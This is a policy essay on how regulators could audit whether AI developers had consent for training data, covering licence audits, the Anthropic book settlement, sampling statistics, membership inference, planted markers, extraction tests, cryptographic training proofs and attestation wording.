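Content Credentials record a file's history. A camera can attach a signed record to a photograph, and editing software can add an entry when someone crops it. The signature lets an auditor check which device or program signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. But a person who photographs someone else's print would get a genuine record for the new file. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of such methods, points out that a file can have "a known source and uncertain permission".

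Cryptography can extend this kind of record to training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the developer commits to a list of data sources and licences, then produces a mathematical proof that the fine-tuned model came from that data. The paper reports that anyone can check the final proof in under 200 milliseconds, although producing it takes roughly 17 to 31 seconds for each training step. The proof would catch a developer that secretly swapped one dataset for another, but not one that listed a false licence, because it checks the calculation and not the accuracy of the list.

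### Audits of dataset licences

Those entries can be unreliable. For a 2023 audit, the Data Provenance Initiative's machine learning and legal experts traced each dataset in 44 popular collections from hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub back to the paper or web page where its compilers had stated their terms. Over half of the licences listed on the hosting sites were wrong, often too permissive. Reading the original pages reduced the share of datasets with no known licence from over 70% to about 30%.

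That audit is now three years old, and hosting sites may have improved. It also mostly traced permission only as far as the compilers, who may have had none from the people whose writing they collected. In late 2024 the Initiative also studied the sources of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences themselves, but more than 80% of the content in the widely used ones came from sources that restricted commercial use.

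Researchers at LG found a similar pattern in 2025 when they built an AI agent to trace the other datasets and sources each dataset depended on. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences allowed commercial use, only 605 (21%) still did once the agent had taken those sources into account. The agent will have made some mistakes, but they are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

These audits covered datasets that anyone can download. Paid licences may be more reliable, because the seller usually promises in the contract that it holds the rights and can be sued if it does not. But their terms are confidential, so they are hard for outsiders to audit. A developer that relies on a public dataset should at least trace it to the original sources rather than copy the licence from the download page.

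### Matching 482,460 books to their owners

The Bartz v Anthropic settlement shows what it takes to find owners on a large scale. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that Anthropic had saved more than 7 million pirated books, but the final list contains only 482,460 works. Many of the 7 million were duplicates. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had to register it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download or come within three months of publication. The list leaves out many books that Anthropic downloaded, though their owners can still sue.

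Nobody had a list of owners to start from. *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), by the authors' lawyers at Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, describes thousands of hours that lawyers and experts spent gathering and matching data to decide which books qualified. They counted books by copyright registration number, which avoided counting editions of the same book separately. Anthropic could have added about 17,000 more books without paying more but did not, which the lawyers took as a sign that the list was nearly complete. This is fairly good evidence, since each added book would have removed a possible lawsuit. But several authors and publishers told the court that their books were missing.

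The settlement's administrator got names and addresses from more than 170 publishers, several writers' organisations, the Copyright Office, Amazon and Bowker, which issues ISBNs in the United States. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential owners. Notices to 506,194 of them, covering 99.5% of the books, did not come back as undeliverable. Not all of these people necessarily read the notice, and one author who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish told the court that she could not understand hers.

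The court put the administrator's expected costs at about $15 million, or $31 a book, excluding the lawyers' work. At that price, tracing the owners of the 9 billion pages in the example developer's crawl would cost about $280 billion. Pages would probably be harder to trace than books, since they have no registration numbers or publishers' catalogues. Britain could not use the American method even for books, because British authors do not register copyright.

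Rights holders claimed 91.3% of the listed books, but the Authors Guild's *anthropic settlement update* says a book counts as claimed if at least one of its rights holders filed. The figure is therefore good evidence that the administrator found at least one rights holder for most books, but weak evidence that it found all of them.

The settlement pays about $3,000 for each book before costs and fees, which the owners divide. For most books, the author and publisher each get half by default, though either can ask to follow the contract instead. Contracts for educational books vary too much for a default, so each claimant states in good faith what the split should be. NDTV reports that textbook authors are receiving only 10% to 15%. Another author, Amy Lupold Bair, said her publisher wanted to give her 10% instead of the usual half.

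Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, blamed some of the disputes on poor record-keeping, because publishers do not always remove a book from their catalogues after returning the rights. She did not think publishers were trying to cheat authors. In September the Authors Guild (2026) asked publishers to give up claims on books long out of print and to compensate authors whose books they had failed to register. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) describes widespread errors in the claims process, which extended the dispute deadline from 30 days to 60.

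If owners cannot agree even with the administrator's help, the dispute goes to a special master, a neutral expert appointed by the court, whose decision is final. This may be harder for authors than for publishers. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports that a textbook authors' association asked the court to recognise the burden on authors, who have fewer resources than publishers to prove their share.

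These disputes show why an auditor checking consent should ask the author as well as the publisher, even when the publisher's papers look complete. If an auditor had asked only HarperCollins about April Henry's novel in 2024, the publisher's records would apparently have confirmed a right it had lost 17 years earlier.

The first payments went out in late November 2026. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website said they would cover about 70% of the award for each book, and that disputed books would wait for a later round. Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026) reports that the novelist Courtney Milan, who received her share, put the first instalment at about $2,200 a book. The rest is due early in 2027. The settlement gives Anthropic no permission for future training, and the company says it did not train any commercially released model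 on the two pirate collections. A developer could not cite a settlement payment as evidence that an author had consented to training.

### How many items an auditor should check

An auditor cannot trace every licensed item, but can learn a lot from a random sample. If a share *d* of all the items is defective, the chance that *n* randomly drawn items are all sound is:

(1 − d)ⁿ

Suppose the auditor draws 299 items from the example developer's licensed data and finds none defective. If 1% of the items were defective, the chance of this result would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% are defective. In a collection of 2 million articles, up to about 20,000 could still be defective. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the collection, so 299 items would also be enough for 200 million articles.

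One defective item in the sample would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The auditor should also check the contract behind that item, because a single bad contract can cover thousands of works. The regulator or auditor must draw the sample from a record that the developer can no longer change. A developer that chose the 299 items could choose the ones with the best paperwork.

The calculation assumes that the auditor gets an answer for every item. If only 60% of owners reply, the auditor must contact about 499 to expect 299 replies, and would still fall short nearly half the time. Contacting about 530 would make at least 299 replies 95% likely.

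Owners who do not reply may differ from those who do, and contacting more people does not solve this problem. An author whose publisher closed in 2003 is harder to reach than one with a recent contract and an agent, and her chain of title is more likely to be broken. Suppose all the owners who reply confirm their licences, but 10% of the silent 40% never gave permission. The true defect rate would be 4%, four times the 1% limit the auditor reported. The auditor should publish the number of silent owners and pursue a random sample of them by telephone or through relatives and former publishers. If all the owners in a sample of 50 have sound chains, the other silent owners are probably not much worse, but if five do not, the 1% claim is clearly wrong.

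The result also depends on whether the auditor samples works or tokens. Suppose the developer's 0.8 trillion licensed tokens consist of 1 million books averaging 133,000 tokens and 667 million articles averaging 1,000:

| | Books | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of works | 0.15% | 99.85% |
| Share of tokens | 17% | 83% |
| Expected number in a sample of 299 works | Less than 1 | More than 298 |
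| Expected number in a sample of 299 tokens | About 50 | About 249 |

If the auditor samples by work, there is a 64% chance that the sample will contain no books. The auditor might truthfully report that fewer than 1% of works were defective even if every book licence were worthless. An auditor who samples by token instead picks 299 random positions in the licensed text and traces the work at each one. Longer works are more likely to be selected, as are works the developer repeated in training. Financial auditors similarly sample by the pound, so that large invoices are more likely to be checked than small ones.

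A sample drawn by token measures how much of the training text had permission, which is the better figure for a developer's overall declaration. It is a poor guide to how many people the developer wronged, because it gives more weight to longer works, and a poet has the same right to refuse as an encyclopaedia's author. The best solution is to draw 299 works from each kind of material, here books and articles, and report the results separately. At three hours to trace each chain of permission, the 598 checks would take one person about a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

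### Certificates and collecting societies as substitutes

Certification could spare a regulator some of this work. Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in 2024 by former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, certifies models trained on material that is licensed, openly licensed, in the public domain or owned by the developer. It refuses models that rely on fair use. A certified developer must also have a reliable way of checking that its licensors hold the rights they license.

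This is a higher standard than any current disclosure law sets, but the certifier relies largely on what the developer tells it and does not write to every author. A certificate is therefore better evidence of a careful licensing process than of consent for a particular novel. The developer also pays for the certificate, so the certifier has the same conflict of interest as a private auditor. A regulator could inspect certified developers less often if the certifier itself traced a random sample of works and published how many chains of permission were broken.

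A collecting society can replace much of the chain, because it has its own agreement with each member. If the society's mandate covers AI training, the developer needs only the society's licence and proof that the work was in its repertoire at the time. The auditor can check the standard membership agreement once and then sample the database, which takes much less work than collecting contracts for each work.

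A collecting society's mandate has to cover the use in question. PRS for Music controls its members' right to perform their songs in public, but training involves copying, which is a separate right. Databases can also contain competing claims, as when two songwriters each register 60% of the same song. And a member cannot give the society rights she has already sold to a publisher.

Some societies and licensors offer an indemnity, a promise to cover the developer's losses if an owner later sues, but this does not make a declaration of consent true. Regular payments are more useful to an auditor, because when a society sends members a statement that lists income from AI training, a novelist can see that someone has licensed her book and object if she never agreed. A developer that licenses directly from publishers could ask them to send their authors the same information.

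## Testing a model for undeclared training data

An auditor who samples from the training data record can find faults only in works that the developer listed. If the example developer trained on a collection of pirated novels and left it out of the record, no sample could include any of the novels. The finished model may still carry traces of them, and researchers have developed several tests for such traces.

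Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that a developer used a work. Licensed and pirated copies have the same text, so, as Shen and colleagues point out, nobody can tell by querying a model whether its developer obtained consent. A positive result is therefore most useful when the work is missing from the record, because the developer then has to explain why.

### Membership inference

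Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. An early paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), treated it as a threat to privacy. One of its datasets held hospital discharge records, so learning that a model was trained on someone's record would reveal that the person had stayed in a hospital.

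The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without the text, and the alternative is that the text was in the training data. The tester computes a score and rejects the null hypothesis if a model trained without the text would be very unlikely to produce that score.

Most scores start from the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. If p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on for n tokens, then:

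loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Training lowers a model's loss on the training text, so a low loss is some evidence that the text was used. But any model will predict a string of clichés well, even one it wasn't trained on. The zlib score corrects for this by comparing the loss with the size of the text after compression, because repetitive text compresses well. Min-K% uses only the least predictable tokens, on the theory that a model that has never seen the text will give a few of them very low probabilities. Another method compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered versions.

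The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects more carefully but costs far more. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and records how the loss varies in each group. The score is then:

Λ = p_in(loss) ÷ p_out(loss)

Here p_in is how likely the observed loss is among models trained with the text, and p_out is how likely it is among models trained without it. Suppose reference models trained with a web page have an average loss of 2.9 on it, those trained without it average 3.0, and the losses in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the example developer's model has a loss of 2.9, Λ is about 1.65. A tester who initially saw a 10% chance that the developer had used the page should raise that estimate only to about 15%.

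A test's true-positive rate is the share of used works that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of unused works that it flags. Loosening the threshold for flagging a work raises both rates. Researchers often summarise a test with the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random used text above a random unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But the AUC averages over every threshold, including ones so loose that the test would flag half of the unused works. To avoid false accusations, a regulator needs to know the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is low, for example 1%.

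### Results on language models

Scores that take little compute had performed badly on language models, and it was unclear whether reference models would help. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, to find out. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of web pages, so they knew exactly which pages were in its training data, and the unused pages were of the same kind as the used ones. They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each test.

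LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model scored 0.553. AUC did not fall steadily with model size, so these results are a weak basis for predicting how well LiRA would work at 400 billion parameters.

Even among the 1,000 pages with the highest scores, only 713 were in the training data. Half the pages in the pool had been used for training, and a share that high makes the test more accurate. If only 10% had been used, there would have been nine unused pages for each used one, and the same threshold would have been right about 22% of the time. Hayes and colleagues also found that many individual answers could change if the model had been trained on the same data in a different order.

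Repetition makes a text easier to detect. Training a model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Developers often repeat books and other material they consider good, so a test may find an undeclared collection of novels more easily than a single web page.

A regulator could not run LiRA on a frontier model this way. Training 128 reference models the size of the example developer's would cost $6.4 billion, at about $50 million each. The regulator would have to use the cheap scores, and recent results for those are poor. *PDR* (2026) reports results for three of them on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, using a benchmark whose unused texts closely resemble the used ones. On six kinds of text, including Wikipedia and medical papers, the average AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about as good as guessing. On computer code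 it was between 0.69 and 0.72.

Larger models may leak slightly more than smaller ones trained on the same data. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), the AUC of the plain loss score on Wikipedia text rises only from 0.51 for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to 0.56 for one with 12 billion.

Tests for fine-tuning data have had weak results, although this data should be easier to detect than pretraining data because there is less of it and the model sees it last. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a new method, reports that common existing scores found only about 15% to 18% of the texts used while wrongly flagging 10% of unused texts. *WildTrace* (2026) also finds that current methods perform poorly on the data developers use in large-scale training after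 the main run.

### The missing set of unused works

These researchers could all measure false positives because they knew which texts the model had not seen, but a novelist testing a commercial model doesn't know this. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem invalidates such tests as proof. The false-positive rate is the chance that the test would flag her novel if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring it directly means retraining the model without the novel, probably many times, which she cannot do because she knows neither the rest of the data nor the training method.

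For comparison, testers usually use works that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. But newer articles mention newer people and events, so the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. Hayes and colleagues say that several papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 with comparisons of this kind, whereas current methods often barely beat guessing when the two groups match. WildTrace shows the same effect with code, where a method's apparent success at detecting training data depended on which subjects the unused examples came from.

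Choosing articles published just before and just after the end of training reduces the difference in dates, but it limits the test to a few weeks of publications. If the developer last crawled the newspaper's site a year earlier, the test would check for articles the developer never had and miss the older ones it used.

A work can also influence a model that never trained on it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was equally likely. A model trained only on Wikipedia would predict the published text better than a version with Leo's name in it, because Wikipedia mentions Harry Potter so often. Similarly, a chatbot's ability to summarise a novel, which some authors have cited in court, is weak evidence that the developer trained on the novel itself, because the summary could have come from reviews.

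*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports that membership inference tests often flagged unused items that closely resembled used ones, and describes how a developer could use such errors in its defence. A developer accused of training on one photograph of a bridge could show the judge that the test also flags similar photographs the developer never used.

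A regulator could get a better comparison set than an outsider could. The code could require the developer to withhold from training a random 0.1% of the documents from each source. For the example developer's crawl, this would be 9 million pages. Running a test on them would show how often it wrongly flags ordinary pages from those sites as training data. They would be less helpful for detecting pirated novels, because a developer hiding a source would not set aside documents from it.

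### Tests over whole datasets

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many texts to test whether a developer trained on a collection, which may be all a newspaper needs to know. Suppose that used articles score lower than comparable unused ones by an average of 0.1 standard deviations. That difference is almost no help in judging a single article. But with 2,500 articles of each kind, the standard error of the difference is √(2 ÷ 2,500), or 0.028 standard deviations. The difference is then about 3.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large about once in 5,000 tests.

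However, any other difference between the two groups could produce the same gap. If the newspaper compares its published articles with unpublished drafts, the model may predict the published articles better because they are more polished. Averaging over more articles does not help, because the effect of polish also becomes easier to detect. The test also loses power quickly if the developer used only part of the archive. If it used one article in ten, the gap shrinks to 0.01 standard deviations, and the newspaper needs 100 times as many articles to detect it.

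*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that owners rarely keep a comparable unpublished set, and that a developer could train on any set the owner disclosed. It proposes that an arbiter generate artificial texts in the owner's style and adjust the scores for differences between real and artificial writing. The paper acknowledges that generating the texts can itself introduce differences. In court, the parties would probably then argue over whether the adjustment was right.

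Most dataset tests also need the model's probabilities for each token, which many commercial services do not provide. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test called CatShift that needs only the model's output. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of the dataset and compares its completions of the remaining texts before and after. If the model was trained on the dataset and has partly forgotten it, its completions should change more than if it was not. The paper reports strong results on open and commercial models. The tester still needs permission to fine-tune the model, and also needs texts that were certainly not in its training data to establish how much change is normal.

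### Markers planted before publication

An owner who plans ahead can create a comparison set that really is comparable. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings of letters, hides one in the code of an article's web page, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later, a tester ranks all 1,000 by the model's loss. If the model never saw the marker, the published string is equally likely to have any rank. Zhang and colleagues show that the false-positive rate is then at most:

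k ÷ N

where N is the number of strings and k is the lowest rank the tester will accept as evidence. Accepting only the top 10 of 1,000 gives a rate of at most 1%, even if the tester knows nothing about the training data. The owner has to choose the string at random, and other people must not copy it, which is unlikely with a hidden string of gibberish.

Getting the model to memorize the marker is harder. In 2024, Meeus and colleagues planted "copyright traps" in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Medium-length traps repeated 100 times were undetectable, while long traps repeated 1,000 times could be detected with an AUC of 0.75.

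A large publisher can get around this by pooling results from many articles. If it puts a different random string in each of 10,000 articles and the developer used none of them, the published strings should rank at the 50th percentile on average, with a standard error of about 0.29 percentage points. An average at the 49th percentile would be strong evidence that the developer used the articles, because a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 times. Drafts cannot support such a fine comparison, because nobody chose at random which version to publish.

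Ordinary data cleaning can remove hidden markers. The example developer's software keeps only the main text of a page, and its filters remove gibberish. A developer could also deliberately find and remove the markers while keeping the articles.

A watermark in the wording is harder to remove. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them as it writes or rewrites the text. If a model's output later favours the same list, the model has probably trained on watermarked text. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a tester can detect this with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. But an archive of 2 million articles is only about 0.01% of the example developer's training tokens, and few novelists would let software reword their books.

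Photographers also have difficulty detecting the use of their work when it is a small share of the training data. Jia and colleagues reproduce results from a benchmark of nine methods for marking pictures. Five of the methods could verify that the developer had used the dataset when 10% of the training pictures carried a mark, but none could at 2%. The best method's detection rate for individual samples fell from 98% to 69%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. One photographer's work would make up far less than 2% of a large image dataset.

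### Extracting memorised passages

The most persuasive test is to make the model reproduce the work. If a short prompt from the start of a chapter produces the next two pages word for word, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence if the passage is long and unpredictable and the prompt did not contain it. A common minimum length is 50 tokens, or two to three sentences.

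Famous books can be easy to extract from a model. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. Most of the books they tested were much harder to extract. In November 2025 a Munich court relied on similar evidence when it ruled against OpenAI in a case over nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts.

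For less famous works, a failure to extract the text is almost no evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues tried extraction on the 713 pages that LiRA had correctly identified as training data. The easiest page would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. Developers can also filter long quotations from a chatbot's output without removing anything from the model, so a regulator should test the model with its filters off.

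Extracting a passage from a model doesn't show which copy the model learned it from. The model may have learned a famous passage from hundreds of quotations on fan sites. A whole chapter of an obscure novel is better evidence that the model was trained on the book itself, but the text could have come from a licensed ebook, a pirated one or both.

### How many accusations would be wrong

Suppose a regulator tests one million works, and the example developer used 10% of them. The test detects 20% of used works and has a false-positive rate of 1%. That is much better than the usual scores on fine-tuned models.

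The regulator rightly flags 20% of the 100,000 used works, or 20,000. It wrongly flags 1% of the 900,000 unused works, or 9,000. So about 69% of its 29,000 flags are correct, and it misses 80,000 used works. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions:

| Share of works used | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
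| 10% | 20% | 1% | 20,000 | 9,000 | 69% |
| 1% | 20% | 1% | 2,000 | 9,900 | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 1% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 17% | 10% | 17,000 | 90,000 | 16% |

The regulator would not know what share of the works was used, because that is what it is trying to find out. It might not know the false-positive rate either, for the reasons Zhang and colleagues give. So it could have a list of 29,000 flagged works without knowing whether 69% or 17% of the flags were right.

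The regulator could still use the list to decide where to look. In the first case, a flagged work is about seven times as likely to be in the training data as one picked at random. The regulator could require the developer to search its stored data for all 29,000 works, which would settle most of the doubtful ones. If the flags were concentrated in one publisher's catalogue, the auditor could start with that publisher's contracts. Jia and colleagues similarly say that a sensitive test on images may justify a closer look, but that a public accusation needs much stronger evidence.

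The regulator should also be wary of test results that owners submit. If 1,000 publishers whose books the developer never used each run a test with a 1% false-positive rate, about ten will get a positive result, and those ten are the most likely to complain. A membership test can therefore help the regulator direct an audit, but it will rarely be enough to decide a case. Markers and long extracted passages are stronger evidence, but they are available only to owners who planted a marker in time or whose work the model memorised.

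### Evidence made during training

The developer could produce much better evidence if it started before the training run. The simplest method is a commitment, in which the developer hashes each document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one short string is left. It sends that string to the regulator and keeps the documents. As with the hashes of test logs, any later change to the documents would be detectable.

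This structure, called a Merkle tree, also makes it easy to prove that a document was on the list. For the example developer's 9 billion pages, the proof for one page needs at most 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte. One processor working at a gigabyte a second could hash the developer's 15 trillion tokens, roughly 60 terabytes of text, in about 17 hours.

A commitment fixes the list of training data but does not show that the developer trained on it. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a protocol called proof of training data to check this. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier reruns some of the training between saved copies and checks that each rerun ends close to the next copy. It also checks that each copy has a noticeably lower loss on the data it was just trained on, because memorization is strongest for recent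 text. The largest model in their experiments had about 1 billion parameters. The verifier has to see the training data, so developers will want to limit access to a trusted body.

### A zero-knowledge proof, step by step

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used. The fine-tuning scheme of Akgül and colleagues has five steps.

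First, the developer commits to its dataset using a Merkle tree, in which each entry combines a training example with its source, its licence and the software that processed it. The developer also publishes hashes of the starting model and the training settings.

Second, the developer draws a batch of examples for each training step. It can use a public random seed, so that anyone can work out which entries it should have drawn. To keep the selection secret, it instead proves that every example in the batch came from the committed list.

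Third, it proves each update of the model, including the calculation of the loss, the direction in which each parameter should move, and the change actually made. It links the hash of the model before each update to the hash afterwards, so that no update can be left out. The proof system uses whole numbers and approximates some functions, so the scheme limits the rounding errors it will accept.

Fourth, software merges the thousands of separate proofs into one. Fifth, the verifier checks that proof against the published hashes.

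The developer does almost all the work. The final proof is about 4 megabytes and quick to check, but proving a single step can take 38 gigabytes of memory. At 31 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps in sequence would take about 87 hours. Doubling the length of the training texts to 4,096 tokens more than doubled the proving time. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 2% to 3% worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. The proof correctly failed when the researchers secretly altered the learning rate.

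These figures need independent confirmation. The paper describes an epoch (one pass through the data) as 10,000 steps, but even its largest dataset would take fewer than 3,500 steps at the stated batch size of 64.

The scheme is also practical only because it leaves most of the model unchanged. It trains adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. The largest adapter tried would add about 0.2% to the parameter count of a 16,384 by 16,384 block. Proving an update to every parameter is much harder. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, took about 15 minutes per step for an image model with 10 million parameters, and the example developer's model is 40,000 times as large.

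Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of exactly which program ran. Akgül and colleagues report that running their training and sampling software this way increased its running time by 3% to 6%. But the regulator has to trust the chip, which is in a building controlled by the developer or its cloud provider. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment. It let someone with physical access to a server steal the keys that protected areas on Intel and AMD chips use to sign such statements.

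### Proving that nothing else was used

Shen and colleagues distinguish checking that the developer used the data it disclosed from checking that it disclosed all the data it used. They call the second check "very difficult" if the checker does not know what to look for. To show that it used one listed page, the developer needs the page's 34 hashes and a proof of the training step in which the page appeared, but it has to account for every step from the initial random parameters to the released model to show that it used nothing else.

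Even a perfect proof of fine-tuning would not reveal undeclared data, such as pirated novels, that the developer used to train the starting model. To detect such data, the regulator would have to supply or check the random numbers from which the main training run began, then verify the training from there to the finished model.

Spot checks cost less but can miss a small amount of undeclared data. Suppose the example developer divides its main run into 1,000 segments and trains on pirated novels in ten of them. If the regulator reruns 20 random segments, for about $1 million, it has an 18% chance of picking at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, it would have to rerun about 260 segments, for $13 million.

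Even a complete proof covers only the files on the committed list. If the developer had another model rewrite the novels and listed the results as synthetic data, every hash would match. The regulator would also have to check that the model it examined is the one the public uses, since a developer could prove one training run and release a model from another.

A British code could already require developers to file a hash of the dataset before training, keep the copies of the model saved during training, and let the regulator rerun segments of its choice. These steps take less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, which could remain optional until someone shows that they work for a full training run at frontier scale.

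## Writing and enforcing the attestation

A hash filed before training commits a developer to its list of files, but someone still has to declare that the list is complete and that the permissions on it are genuine. In an attestation, a named person signs that declaration and sends it to a public authority. The signer or the company faces consequences if the declaration is false, and its wording determines whether an honest person can sign it.

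### Absolute, knowledge-based and itemised wordings

Clause 5 of the Holmes Bill requires an assurance about "all such data". A regulation that copied it might require the example developer's chief executive to sign the statement "We used all third-party data with the owner's consent." She could not truthfully sign it, because two thirds of the company's tokens came from a web crawl for which it has no contracts. She could not sign even for the licensed material. If one in a thousand of the company's 667 million licensed articles had a broken chain of title, the statement would be false for 667,000 articles.

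Absolute wording is easy to enforce because the regulator needs only one counterexample. But if every frontier developer is in breach on the day it files, the regulator has to choose whom to punish, and a careful company has no advantage over a careless one. The Bill is less strict about bias, since clause 4 would require a company's AI officer to ensure that data is unbiased only "so far as reasonably practicable".

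A knowledge-based attestation would begin "To the best of my knowledge after reasonable inquiry". The chief executive could sign this for the licensed news and books if an auditor's sample had found no defects. She could not sign it for the crawled data, because she knows nobody asked the owners for consent.

Without the words "after reasonable inquiry", an executive who never opened the record could still sign truthfully. British company law already guards against this in section 418 of the Companies Act 2006, which requires directors to state that, as far as they are aware, the auditors have all the relevant information, and that they took the steps they ought to have taken to find out. A director who makes that statement recklessly can commit an offence.

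An itemised wording puts a mark on each part of the record. Suppose the example developer's crawl ran at a steady pace for 30 months, and sites could not refuse it by name for the first seven. Then 7/30 of the crawl, or 2.3 trillion tokens, is unknown. Suppose also that 0.5 trillion of the later tokens are out of copyright. The declaration would then look like this:

| Mark | Data | Trillion tokens | Share |
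|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed | News, books, open-source code and user data | 3.0 | 20.0% |
| Opt-out respected | Later crawled pages whose sites had not objected, and text rewritten from them | 8.7 | 58.0% |
| Lawful without consent | Works out of copyright, and synthetic text with no source document | 1.0 | 6.7% |
| Unknown | Pages crawled in the first seven months | 2.3 | 15.3% |

The chief executive could sign this, but the marks need careful definitions. A company that considers all training to be fair use could put its whole crawl under "lawful without consent" and never reveal whether any site had objected. The code should reserve that mark for material that nobody else holds rights in or that a British exception covers. A company that relies on fair use could say so in a separate column.

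The best declaration probably combines absolute and qualified wording. The signer can state absolutely that the list of sources is complete, because the company controls that. Whether a licence is sound depends on other people's paperwork, so the signer should vouch for it only to the best of their knowledge after inquiry. The signer would declare: "This record lists every source we used to train the model. To the best of my knowledge, after the checks the code requires, each mark in it is correct."

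### Who signs, when, and after what inquiry

The head of data and the chief executive should both sign the attestation. The head of data knows how the company collected its material. The chief executive can pay for an audit or delay a release, and her signature makes it harder to blame a subordinate later. The AI officer in clause 4 could sign in place of the head of data. The Bill would require companies to name this officer in their annual strategic report, so the public would know who was responsible.

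Many of the people who run training would work in California, where British prosecutors cannot easily reach them. If the company's London representative were the only person liable, the company could appoint someone who knew nothing about training. The code should therefore require the people who run training to sign the attestation, wherever they live, and place the main penalty on the company.

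The company should file its attestation before it first supplies the model to British users, and again whenever it adds third-party data, including through fine-tuning. A yearly renewal for models still on sale would reveal expired licences.

The code should also list the checks that count as reasonable inquiry. The company could compare the token count for each source with the training software's logs, since a missing collection would show up as a discrepancy. It could search its stored data for files from known pirate libraries. The manager of each team that collects data could certify that team's part in writing, and an independent auditor could trace a random sample of licences.

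A company that finds a mistake should have to correct it, perhaps within ten working days. Exempting errors below some percentage of the data would be risky, because even 0.1% of the example developer's tokens is 15 billion, or about 113,000 books. The code could instead require a correction whenever an error affects more than 100 works or involves a source of any size that the company now believes to be pirated.

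In March 2025, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined the operator of OnlyFans about £1 million for a comparable mistake. The company had told Ofcom that its age-checking software challenged anyone who appeared to be under 23, but the threshold was 20. The company later reported the error itself. A code should reduce the fine for a company that promptly reports its own error, but should still impose some fine if a basic check would have found the error before filing.

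### What other certificates have changed

After the Enron accounting fraud, American regulators ordered the heads of 947 large companies in June 2002 to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed a month later, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify each quarterly and annual report. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

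Researchers disagree about whether the certificates affected investors. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found no effect. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Florida State University (2007). But *Taking the Oath* found that the 2002 order changed how investors responded to companies' financial reports. Both studies measured investors' behaviour, which is weak evidence about whether executives became more honest.

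Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies did less to inflate their reported profits through accounting estimates and more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending. The certificates were introduced together with stricter audits and a new audit regulator, so they may explain little of the change. An AI developer might similarly stop hiding pirated books and start buying "synthetic" text from a supplier that had rewritten them.

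The threat of prison has been hard to carry out. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. He said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, even though a former finance chief had pleaded guilty to false certification. A fixed list of checks would weaken that defence, because prosecutors could ask whether the executive had carried them out.

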